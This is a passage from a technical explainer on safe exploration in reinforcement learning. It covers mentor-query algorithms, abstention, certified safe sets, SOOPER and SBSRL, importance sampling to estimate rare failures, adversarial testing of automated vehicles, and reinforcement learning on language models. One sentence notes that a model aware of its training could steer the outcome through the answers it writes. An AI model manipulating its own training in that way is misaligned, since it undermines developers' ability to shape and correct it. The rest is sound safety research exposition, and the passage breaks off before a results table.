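The number of sections matters. With only 1,000, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that was wrong on every step would survive with probability at least $e^{-1/2}$, or about 61%. But a suitable number in between always exists as long as the agent's questions become rarer over time. The result holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

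### When asking works

The proof depends on a mentor whose safe action can switch in any pattern from one section to the next. Most mentors are more regular. Suppose the delivery robot's mentor always slows down within some fixed distance of the shaft, but the robot doesn't know the distance. A few answers from the mentor will narrow the distance enough for the robot to know what to do almost everywhere.

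A standard measure of this regularity is the *VC dimension* of the set of policies the mentor might be following. When there are two actions, it is the largest number of inputs on which those policies can produce every possible combination of actions. For the slowing-down rule it is 1, because a mentor who slows down at two metres can't be going at full speed at one metre. In the construction above, it equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit.

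Plaut and colleagues prove that asking works if the VC dimension is finite and no small region receives too large a share of the inputs. If an adversary can choose the inputs one at a time, they require a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best learner. The slowing-down rule doesn't meet this stricter condition, but they show that asking can still work for some sets of policies that don't meet it.

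Their algorithm must be given the set of candidate policies. It assigns each one a weight and queries the mentor at random times. After each of these queries, it lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently from the mentor. On other steps, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight. It takes the action that policy proposes if it has a record of the mentor taking the same action at a nearby input. Otherwise, it queries the mentor.

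The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each departure to $L$ times the largest distance that counts as nearby. The total added risk is at most the number of departures times this limit. Plaut and colleagues choose the distance so that the total goes to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent also asks the mentor questions less and less often.

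Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an agent that runs for $T$ steps with $n$ features describing each input has a regret of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and asks $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ questions. For a million steps and one feature, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions. With ten features, the regret is 0.52 and the agent asks about 720,000 questions, which means it asks for help on about 72% of its steps.

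### When an action changes what comes next

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't account for the agent's own actions having led it somewhere worse. It also has no reward apart from survival. In their 2025 paper on irreversible environments, which named the Heaven or Hell problem, Plaut and colleagues removed both restrictions. The agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 in a world with infinitely many states, no resets and moves it cannot undo. Its regret is the gap between its total reward and that of a mentor who started in the same state but chose their own actions.

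The proof starts from any algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions when it is given the right answer every time. The first step restricts it to learning from questions asked at random times, which adds some mistakes. The second step adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar states, which makes the agent's total added risk go to zero. The last step keeps the algorithm unchanged and reinterprets "catastrophe" as a move into worse states than the mentor's action would have led to. If the total added chance of such moves is $\delta$, the agent's regret is at most $(T+1)\delta$, because even a permanent mistake adds at most 1 to the regret per step. The regret per step therefore goes to zero as $\delta$ does.

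Earlier guarantees for agents with mentors in such environments covered only finitely many states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Here the regret and the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten features ($n = 10$) and a million steps ($T = 10^6$), this is still about 530,000 questions.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how far a new state is from the ones it has asked about, and detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still a major open problem. The measure must also reflect danger. They give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent's representation would have to place the two spots far apart. Risk does jump this way at the edge of a lift shaft, where the last centimetre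 of floor is next to the first centimetre of empty air. A robot that used physical distance would apply "keep rolling" to both.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor. Regret is the shortfall from what the mentor would have achieved, so an agent can have no regret and still be destroyed if its mentor would also have driven into the shaft. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

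### A safe way to do nothing

A mentor may also be too expensive, or unavailable when needed. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has nobody to ask but can always decline to act. At each step it sees an input $x$ and can either *abstain*, for a reward of exactly 0, or *commit* and follow a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well at one familiar input, which they place at the origin, so the distance $\|x\|$ measures how unfamiliar an input is. The reward for committing is *Lipschitz*, meaning it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A delivery robot that could refuse any trip would be an example.

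When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have brought, so it has to commit sometimes. Liaw and Plaut first prove that an agent that commits on the very first input, without checking how unfamiliar it is, can have infinite expected regret. Let the reward for committing be $1 - L\|x\|$. By abstaining, the agent could have had 0, so its regret on the first step is at least

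$$0 - (1 - L\|x_1\|) = L\|x_1\| - 1.$$

Regret on later steps is never negative, so nothing the agent does afterwards can reduce this. The expected total regret is at least $L$ times the average distance, minus 1, and for some distributions the average distance is infinite. The standard Cauchy distribution is one example, even though half of all inputs lie within 1 of the origin. Distances from 10 to 100 add about 1.5 to the average, distances from 100 to 1,000 add about another 1.5, and each further tenfold range adds about the same amount.

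Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability instead of always. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every option once, so the theorem applies to them.

Caution can also fail. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the origin, where $T$ is also the number of steps. In a good world, committing always earns 1. In a bad world it earns $1 - L\|x\|$, which here is $1 - LT$. A coin toss picks the world, and until the agent commits, it sees exactly the same things in both. Let $q$ be the probability that it ever commits. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it is in the bad world and loses at least $LT - 1$. If it never does, there is a 50% chance that it is in the good world and has given up $T$. Its expected regret is therefore at least

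$$q\,\frac{LT-1}{2} + (1-q)\,\frac{T}{2}.$$

With $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, this is about 500 for every value of $q$. The regret grows in proportion to $T$ whatever the agent does, as it did with the two doors.

### The trusted region

Between these extremes, some inputs are unfamiliar enough for the agent to learn from but not enough to ruin it. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a *trusted region* of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes of side $T^{-1/(n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In each cube, it commits and tracks the average reward until that average, plus an allowance for noise and for variation within the cube, falls below zero. From then on, it abstains in that cube. The algorithm can tolerate mistakes in the region because no single one loses much more than $L\ln T$.

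The method scales poorly as features are added. For a million steps, the radius is 13.8, and the region contains about 2,800 cubes with one feature, about 600,000 with two and about 44 million with three. With three features there are about 44 cubes for every step, so the agent may never visit most of them.

Apart from constants, the regret is at most

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr(\|x\| \ge \ln T).$$

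The second term is the regret from abstaining outside the region. It grows more slowly than $T$ for any fixed distribution of inputs, though for Cauchy inputs and a million steps it is about 46,000. The first term is the more serious problem. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$, so the bound can improve on this only once the first term falls below $T$. If the constants are all 1, that takes about 25 million steps with one feature and about $10^{39}$ with three.

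The algorithm did far better than this bound in simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 steps. Liaw and Plaut compared it with a standard algorithm that explores without caution. Both did well when committing was safe everywhere. They also did well when the reward was $1 - |x|$ and inputs came from a normal distribution, because very unfamiliar inputs rarely appeared. With the same reward and Cauchy inputs, the standard algorithm had enormous losses, while the cautious algorithm still learned where to commit. Caution was needed only where extreme inputs were both dangerous and reasonably common.

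No mistake in this model is strictly fatal, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, because any finite loss becomes tolerable if $T$ is large enough. The algorithm must also be given $L$ and the amount of noise. Above all, abstaining must be safe at every moment, as it is for a robot parked at its depot but not for a car at motorway speed.

### Certifying the next step

A machine that can't simply stop may still have a cautious way of operating that its designers trust. The difficulty is moving beyond it without an accident. One approach is to start with a small set of states or settings that the designers know to be safe and expand it using measurements.

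Suppose the corridor floor slopes towards the lift shaft and the robot starts to slide at a tilt of 10 degrees. The designers know that the tilt changes by at most 4 degrees per metre. At its starting point the robot measures a tilt of 3 degrees, with an error of at most 1 degree, so the true tilt is no more than 4. At a distance of $d$ metres, the tilt is then at most

$$4 + 4d \text{ degrees},$$

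which stays within 10 as long as $d$ is no more than 1.5. The robot has certified every point within a metre and a half without visiting any of them. It moves one metre towards the shaft and measures 5 degrees. The tilt there is at most 6, which certifies another metre. If it moves that metre and measures 8 degrees, the tilt may be 9, and the robot can certify only another 25 centimetres. Its steps get shorter as it approaches the danger.

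The certificate depends on the figure of 4 degrees per metre, which is wrong at the edge of the shaft because the floor drops away suddenly there. It would be better to measure the distance to the edge, because that changes by at most one metre for every metre the robot travels.

Sui and colleagues (2015) and Turchetta and colleagues (2016) developed methods of this kind that use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a best estimate $\mu(z)$ for every point $z$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, which is small near past measurements and grows further away. The learner treats a point as safe if even the worst value in its confidence interval is acceptable. It then measures a point in the safe set where it is still uncertain, which shrinks the intervals, so more points qualify as safe.

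The intervals must be right everywhere at once, which makes them wide. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a result that puts the truth within $\beta\sigma(z)$ of $\mu(z)$ at every point, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\big(\Gamma + 1 + \ln(m/\delta)\big)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of quantities the learner models, $\Gamma$ is the most information that its measurements could have provided, and $B$ is a limit on how irregular the true function can be. With $B = 2$, $\Gamma = 5$, $m = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 6.2, so the intervals are about three times as wide as the usual two standard deviations. The designers have to know $B$ in advance. If they set it too low, the robot may certify something fatal as safe.

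### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, note that early methods of this kind typically handle only a few parameters. Their own system, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator or from old data. It learns a model of the world that also estimates its own uncertainty, and it gives each run a budget $d$ for harm. A newly learned policy controls the robot as long as

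$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The first term is the harm so far. $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a deliberately high estimate of the harm to come if the robot takes action $a_t$ and then follows the cautious policy, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10 and the harm so far is 4. The robot goes ahead if the second term is 5, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 7, because the total would exceed the budget.

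SOOPER trains the new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious one would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid the handover wherever it can safely earn more.

At the start, the best policy may look too dangerous under these pessimistic estimates. If the learner looked for reward only among policies it had already certified, it might never collect the data needed to certify a better one. SOOPER therefore gives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, even those where the model predicts little reward. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode, and that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks to zero.

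They tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the robot's dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout learning in all five, and it matched or beat every other method that also stayed within budget. They then trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, sending it commands 60 times a second. In five repeats, the car kept to its budget and ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as its cautious starting policy.

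Vignola and colleagues' system, SBSRL, handles uncertainty by drawing a finite number of possible worlds at random and requiring the policy to be safe in all of them, with some margin. If it draws enough worlds, at least one is probably close to the real one. A fully pessimistic learner would instead check each policy against the worst world that fits the data, but that is usually too hard to compute.

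The number of worlds needed for the guarantee can be very large. Suppose the system models one quantity with $B = 2$, and a randomly drawn curve has about a 5% chance of staying as close to its average as required. Their formula then requires about 440 worlds for 95% confidence. With four such quantities, it requires about 1.4 billion. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but a system that uses fewer than the formula requires no longer has the guarantee.

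In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL stayed within its limits in every episode and came close to the best possible performance. A version that checked only the average world broke the limits in both tasks, so checking the sampled worlds helped SBSRL stay within them. On a race car with a similar obstacle, SBSRL used a group of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. It improved on a policy learned from recorded drives and stayed safe in three repeats.

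Its guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only policies that the learner can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. If the best policy can be reached only through unsafe ones, the learner may never find it.

Both systems limit *expected* harm, which is weaker than ruling out a harmful event. If a fall counts as 100 and the limit is 1, a policy that falls in one run out of a hundred is still within the limit. Both systems also learn in episodes, after which somebody returns the car to the start, and both papers leave learning without resets to future work. A race car that hits a tyre can drive again, so these experiments are evidence about avoiding recoverable mistakes rather than fatal ones.

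### What a safety filter prevents the learner from learning

All of these methods keep the learner out of places it has little information about, so it learns little more about them. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm never returns to a cube it has ruled out, and it collects no data outside the trusted region.

This makes some errors permanent. The delivery robot would need about 30,000 safe trips to show that the shortcut was worth taking. A filter that required this evidence before the first trip would block the shortcut for ever, even after the caretaker put a door on the shaft. As in the hot stove effect, experience tends not to correct a filter that is too strict, but it tends to correct one that is too lax if the record of the accident survives.

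SOOPER and SBSRL reduce this drawback by making the learner gather information near the limits of what it can safely do. SOOPER gives a bonus for uncertainty, while SBSRL requires a minimum amount of it along each planned run. The learner gets data about the approach to danger, but it still has to infer what lies beyond, and that inference depends on the smoothness its designers assumed.

Another remedy is to give the agent examples of the failures missing from its own data. Li, Lei and colleagues (*Failure-Aware RL*, 2026) trained a robot arm to push objects and kick a ball without causing failures that need a person to step in. Before the arm began to learn by itself, they gave it demonstrations of the task, of failures and of escapes from near-failures. They used these demonstrations to train a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead and a recovery policy that takes over when the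 model predicts one.

In four simulated tasks, this reduced the number of episodes with a failure by an average of 43.6% compared with the same learner without protection. On a real arm, over 50 training episodes in each of three tasks, it reduced failures by 73.1%. Final reward was slightly lower than the unprotected learner's in one of the real tasks and higher in the other two. Replacing the failure model with a simpler predictor increased failures in the simulated ball game by 92%.

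The protected learner still failed often, in about 900 to 3,400 episodes over a million simulated steps, depending on the task. Li and colleagues did not update the recovery policy while the arm was learning, because it had too few failures to learn from. The protection therefore depends heavily on the failures that somebody thought to demonstrate.

Those demonstrations were easy to collect. A person steered the real arm by remote control into the failures it was likely to meet, which took 10 to 20 minutes per task, and the researchers only assumed that the "fragile" object it pushed into a wall was fragile. Recording real falls down a lift shaft would destroy a robot each time.

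## Making rare disasters common in simulation

A simulated fall does no damage, but in an ordinary simulation, how often the robot falls still depends on its policy and the simulated building. A cautious robot's simulated data therefore have the same gaps as its real data. Whoever runs the simulator can fill those gaps by starting the robot beside the shaft, making accidents more likely than they are in reality, or adding an opponent that learns to cause accidents.

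Some researchers make rare disasters common in simulation to estimate how often a finished policy fails, and others do it to train a policy that fails less often. Estimation is the simpler problem because the policy stays fixed.

### Starting next to the danger

In the passage with five doors, the robot goes through each door with probability 0.05, so it reaches the shaft about once in 3.2 million attempts. If the simulator starts the robot at the fifth door, it reaches the shaft once in 20 attempts, which makes data about the last door plentiful.

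Testers can also estimate how often the robot would reach the shaft from the beginning. They start 1,000 runs at each door and count how many get through. About 50 do, so the estimated probability for each door is 0.05, with a relative error of about 14%. Multiplying the five estimates gives about $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$, with a relative error of about 31%. This takes 5,000 short runs, whereas ordinary attempts would need about 32 million to be as accurate. The technique is a simple form of *multilevel splitting*. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) names it and importance sampling as the two main methods for estimating rare events.

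The calculation works because a robot at the fifth door is in the same state however it got there. In a more complicated task, testers have to choose starting states that the agent could actually reach. A car that starts at motorway speed two metres behind a stationary lorry will crash under any policy, so testers learn nothing about the agent from the crash.

### Making falls more likely

The shortcut has no doors to start from, because chance decides whether the robot falls. Suppose testers want to estimate the probability of a fall, which is really 0.001, from 1,000 simulated trips. At the real probability they expect one fall, and the standard deviation of the number of falls is

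$$\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 1.$$

The relative error is therefore about 100%.

*Importance sampling* makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. The testers raise the simulated probability of a fall to 0.1. (The altered distribution is called the *proposal*.) They then give each fall a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one, which is $0.001/0.1 = 0.01$. If $K$ falls occur, the estimate is

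$$\frac{0.01 \times K}{1{,}000}.$$

The expected number of falls is 100, which gives the correct answer of 0.001. The standard deviation of $K$ is now $\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 9.5$, so the relative error is about 9.5%.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the formula for ordinary sampling. With a true probability $\mu$ and $N$ trials, the relative error is

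$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}}.$$

The testers would need 111,000 ordinary trips to get the error down to 9.5% on the shortcut. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, getting the error below 10% would take about $10^{11}$ trials.

The same data can correct the average reward. A safe trip has a weight of $0.999/0.9 = 1.11$, so 900 safe trips and 100 falls give

$$\frac{900 \times 1.11 \times 2 + 100 \times 0.01 \times (-10{,}000)}{1{,}000} = -8.002,$$

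which is the true value. Without the weights, the average would be −998.2.

This example is circular, because the testers had to know the probability of a fall to calculate the weight. In practice they would know the probability of a cause of falls. Suppose they know that a wheel slips beside the shaft on one trip in 100, but not how often the robot recovers. They make a wheel slip on every simulated trip, which gives each trip a weight of 0.01. If the robot fails to recover from one slip in ten, they see about 100 falls in 1,000 trips and again estimate 0.001. They can measure the probability of a slip without risking a fall by driving the real robot on the same kind of floor, far from the shaft.

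### How common to make the disaster

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, applied this idea to value estimates in reinforcement learning. In their model, the agent's actions don't affect whether the rare event happens, as when a gust of wind rolls a robot over. They assume they know the event's real probability and can change only that probability in the simulator. The agent follows a fixed policy. At each step, their algorithm multiplies the bootstrapped target by a weight, which is the real probability of what happened (event or no event) divided by its simulated probability.

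The algorithm also adjusts the simulated probability as it runs, moving it toward the rare event's share of the total value, with gains and losses both counted as positive amounts. On the shortcut, falls contribute $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$ and safe trips contribute about 2, so the robot should fall on 10 of every 12 simulated trips, or 83%. The table shows the effect for 1,000 trips.

| Simulated chance of a fall | Expected falls | Relative error of the fall rate | Standard error of the average reward (true value −8) |
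|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 9.5% | 0.97 |
| 0.83 | 833 | 1.4% | 0.28 |

In a test on small random problems with a rare event of probability 0.001, Frank and colleagues gave ordinary value learning 2,300 steps for each step of their own method, so that it had a 90% chance of meeting the event at least once in those steps. Their method still produced better estimates. They also tested a planning agent for a telecommunications network that joined ten cities with no spare links, so any broken link cut the network in two. The true failure rate of each link was about once in 1,460 days, and the algorithm raised this to about once in 54 days. Its estimates settled quickly, while ordinary estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

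### Training on rare events

The network agent did not improve, because the algorithm only measured its policy. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) trains the policy while adjusting the proposal. It changes *environment variables*, conditions such as the wind that chance decides in reality but a simulator can set. After each simulated run, it makes a weighted update to the policy, then adjusts the proposal to reduce the variance of those updates. This adjustment tends to make an event more common if it has a large effect on the expected return. Frank and colleagues had to specify the rare event in advance, whereas *OFFER* learns which settings matter.

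Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. In their version, 1% of episodes had a landscape shifted sideways and penalties 1,000 times larger. An ordinary learner improved at the normal episodes, which made up almost all of its data, but its overall performance hardly changed. OFFER raised the probability of the shifted landscape to about 0.8 and learned to handle it. This slowed its learning on the normal episodes, but they contributed little to the total penalty. In a second task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, occasionally with a wall nearby. OFFER learned to avoid the wall, while the ordinary learner could not solve the task.

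During training, the weights keep the policy from becoming too cautious. If the real chance of a fall were 1 in 100,000, the shortcut would be worth about 1.9 and would beat the detour. But a robot trained without weights, in a simulator where it fell on one trip in ten, would value the shortcut at about −998 and never use it. The weights matter less for what the robot does after a wheel has slipped, because as long as it can detect the slip, the best response doesn't depend on how often slips happen.

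In another version of Mountain Car, the car could not detect the shift, so it had to drive the same way in both landscapes. The best compromise depended on how often the shift really occurred. OFFER raised the shift's probability in simulation to about 90%, and the weights corrected for this so that the compromise still reflected the true probability of 1%.

*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies a weighted form of Q-learning to networks of small servers placed near mobile users. The agent decides where to keep a backup copy of a user's service in case a server fails. It trains in a simulator where failures are common, then works in a network where they are rare. In simulations based on recorded data, it reduced the costs of failures compared with ordinary Q-learning.

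### Failures of weaker agents

A simulator may have thousands of possible settings, and testers may not know which ones are dangerous. A good agent fails too rarely for testers to find them by chance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied an agent that had to keep a simulated human body standing. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, it typically fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testers who chose starting poses at random would have needed more than 300,000 further episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

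However, earlier versions of the same agent had fallen often, and the training records included their starting poses. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To find a failure of the final agent, they drew 10,000 poses, picked the one with the highest predicted chance of a fall and ran the agent from there. They repeated this until it fell. They did the same for a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall.

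The table shows how many episodes it takes to find one failure (the median over five agents) and to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

| Task | One failure, random testing | One failure, with predictor | Failure rate, random testing | Failure rate, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

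Uesato and colleagues calculated that the predictor found failures with 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer in standing. Estimating the failure rate took 14 times fewer episodes in driving and 34 times fewer in standing. Estimating the rate is harder because the test must cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. They therefore multiplied each start's natural frequency by the square root of its predicted chance of failure, rather than testing only the worst-looking starts. Of two equally common starts, one with a predicted chance of 1% would be tested ten times as often as one with 0.01%. They then weighted the results to correct for the changed frequencies.

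The researchers also restarted the final agent from every start that had led to a failure in training. In the standing task, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor. For one of the five agents, it found no fall, but random testing later found one. An agent can learn to handle the starts on which it once failed and still fail on others, so passing a test made up of past failures is weak evidence of safety.

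The researchers also used the predictor to choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of the standing agent from different stages of training. In 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the versions never fell, so this testing could not rank them. Testing with the predictor picked a version that was more than three times as reliable. Later versions were not always safer, so choosing the last one would have been a poor rule.

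The method assumes that the final agent fails in much the same way as its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't enough if the final agent fails in an entirely different way. This might happen if some mistakes become possible only once an agent is skilled.

### Adversaries that act throughout an episode

Uesato and colleagues controlled only how an episode began. Xu and colleagues trained an adversary to control chance events at every step, such as the movements of other cars, and weighted each step separately. In a small grid world with moving lava, where the agent failed in about 0.4% of episodes, their estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. The reduction in simulated steps was smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884, because episodes with the adversary were longer.

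Some adversaries only search for failures. Corso and colleagues warn that such a search may keep returning to one kind of failure, such as the most likely one or the first one it found. They train several proposals together so that each can cover different failures.

An adversary can also succeed by causing crashes that nobody could have avoided, such as by swerving into the next car at the last moment. *Dynasto* (2026) trains a hostile driver on a simulated two-lane highway with a reward that depends on both whether a collision happens and whether it is valid. When the hostile car is in front, for example, the safe-distance calculation accounts for how hard each car can brake. The aim is to collect plausible crashes that reveal a fault in the car under test.

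### Testing and training automated vehicles

Automated driving is the main practical use of these methods. Dangerous events are rare and scattered over a huge number of possible traffic situations, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) named in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

Their approach simulates traffic in which other road users behave normally most of the time but occasionally make a dangerous move. An early version, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), produced much the same overall pattern of gaps between vehicles as natural traffic over 2,000 km of simulated driving, but many more close encounters. In 2023, Feng and other researchers introduced *dense reinforcement learning*, which drops uneventful driving from the training data. The networks that choose manoeuvres train only on safety-critical moments,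 and test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023). According to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), the university's use of AI has cut the test miles required by 99.9%.

The group has since built these methods into a proposed driving test. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test track. The first part of the test starts the car in danger states, such as another car cutting in at a chosen distance and speed. The testers grade each case by how hard human drivers brake in such situations. Autoware crashed in 14 of the 46 cutting-in cases and passed only 6 of the 14 scenario types.

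In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in traffic that made dangerous moves more often than normal. After correction by importance sampling, its estimated crash rate was $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also revealed a fault nobody had been looking for. If another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular position relative to Autoware, Autoware replanned its route and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

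Autoware crashed fairly often, about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would have produced 100 crashes in 33,000 miles, enough to estimate the crash rate with a relative error of 10%. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 33 million miles, and accelerated testing would save the most in such cases. The Autoware result therefore shows that the procedure works on a full driving system, but it isn't a hard test of how well the procedure measures very small risks.

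The most recent work is on training rather than testing. Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan research, describes a "seesaw problem", in which training on variations of one failure fixes it but another failure then appears. His group found that training works better on crashes and near misses together than on crashes alone. In simulation, near misses are about 1,000 times more common than crashes, and unlike crashes they include a successful escape. This fits the racing experiments of Kompella and colleagues, whose agents benefited from keeping the moments before and after the car left the track. Michigan Engineering reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the test track, but without the crash rates behind that figure, it is hard to tell how close the improved car's safety is to a human driver's.

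### What the simulator has to get right

A badly chosen proposal can make an estimate worse. Suppose half of the robot's falls follow a slip and half follow a bump from a passer-by, so each kind has a real probability of 0.0005 per trip. The testers raise the probability of a slip fall to 0.1, but their new settings unintentionally lower the probability of a bump fall to 0.00001. Each bump fall then has a weight of 50. In 99% of tests of 1,000 trips, no bump fall occurs and the estimate is about 0.0005, half the true rate. In nearly all the others, one occurs and the estimate jumps to about 0.05, 50 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but almost every one is wrong, and the 100 or so slip falls in each test make its estimate look precise. In long episodes, where each step has its own weight, the curse of horizon can make this worse.

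Corso and colleagues describe a safeguard called *defensive* importance sampling, which includes the natural distribution among the proposals. If half the trips use the real probabilities, and the weights take this into account, no weight can exceed 2. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the adversarial ones and using the estimate from the random tests if they find several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing.

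If the testers are wrong about the real probabilities, their estimate will be wrong too. For example, if they believe a wheel slips on one trip in 100 when it really slips on three, their estimated fall rate will be a third of the true one, however many trips they simulate. Frank and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to learn these probabilities from data, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

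Automated-driving researchers check their simulators against crash records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, simulated traffic at a roundabout crashed $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ times per kilometre, compared with $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$ for real traffic. The simulated traffic that Liu and colleagues used for Autoware also came within about 3% of the real crash rate. However, researchers can't use crash records of human drivers to confirm how people would behave around an automated car that drives differently from a human.

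Importance sampling also has to cover every failure that could really happen, and it cannot do so if the simulator is unable to produce some of them. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware only in daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, so its estimated crash rate does not include skids on ice. If a simulated building has no lift shaft, the delivery robot's estimated rate of falls will be zero under every proposal, and the robot will not learn to avoid lift shafts during training.

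## Language models trained on their own answers

A language model can make millions of mistakes while training on mathematics questions, because a wrong answer does no lasting damage and each question starts afresh, whereas a single mistake may destroy the delivery robot. But the model still learns only from the answers it writes, so if it never writes a correct answer to some problem, training has no correct answer to reinforce.

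### The sampling loop

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the network gives each possible next token. The environment only adds the chosen token to the text, so after the prompt, the model's own choices determine which states it visits.

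In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks each finished answer, for example by comparing a final number with the right one or by running code on tests. At each training step, the current model writes several answers, often 8 or 16, to each prompt in a batch. The program scores each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training, typically with GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely, and the updated model writes the answers for the next step. In principle, a model aware of its training could influence the outcome through the answers it writes.

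The prompts usually come from a fixed list, but the ones the model can learn from change as the model does. As in *POPE*, a prompt contributes no update when all its answers are wrong. The same is true when all are right, so at any moment the model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ of its answers are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$.

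### Why rare answers get small updates

To see how an answer's own probability affects its update, suppose that the model chooses among whole answers. It gives each answer $y$ a number $z_y$ and picks it with probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}.$$

The expected reward is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Raising $z_y$ slightly raises $\pi(y)$ at the rate $\pi(y)(1-\pi(y))$ and lowers the probability of every other answer $y'$ at the rate $\pi(y)\pi(y')$. Adding up the effects on $J$ gives the *policy gradient*:

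$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

The bracket is how much better the answer is than the average, and the factor in front is the answer's probability. An answer with probability 0.0001 therefore gets an average push 1,000 times weaker than an equally good answer with probability 0.1. The factor also weakens the push against bad answers, including rare harmful ones.

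In practice, the weak average push consists of no push at nearly every step and a normal one occasionally. With eight samples, the chance that a step contains the rare answer is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^8 \approx 0.0008,$$

or 0.08%. The answer turns up about once in every 1,250 times that the prompt does. If a training run uses each prompt ten times, there is a 99.2% chance that the answer never appears.

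Rare answers also become common slowly, as in ray interference. If only one answer earns a reward, its probability at first grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of that probability. Doubling the probability from 0.0001 therefore takes about 100 times as long as doubling it from 0.01. This calculation treats each answer separately, but real networks share parameters, so success on one problem can make success on others more likely.

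### Changing the starting chance

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting probability matters. They used reinforcement learning to train models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding an answer only if it contained the whole quotation, with a penalty for length. Before the reinforcement learning, they used supervised training to make two altered copies of each model, one more likely to produce the quotation and one less likely. The table shows the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

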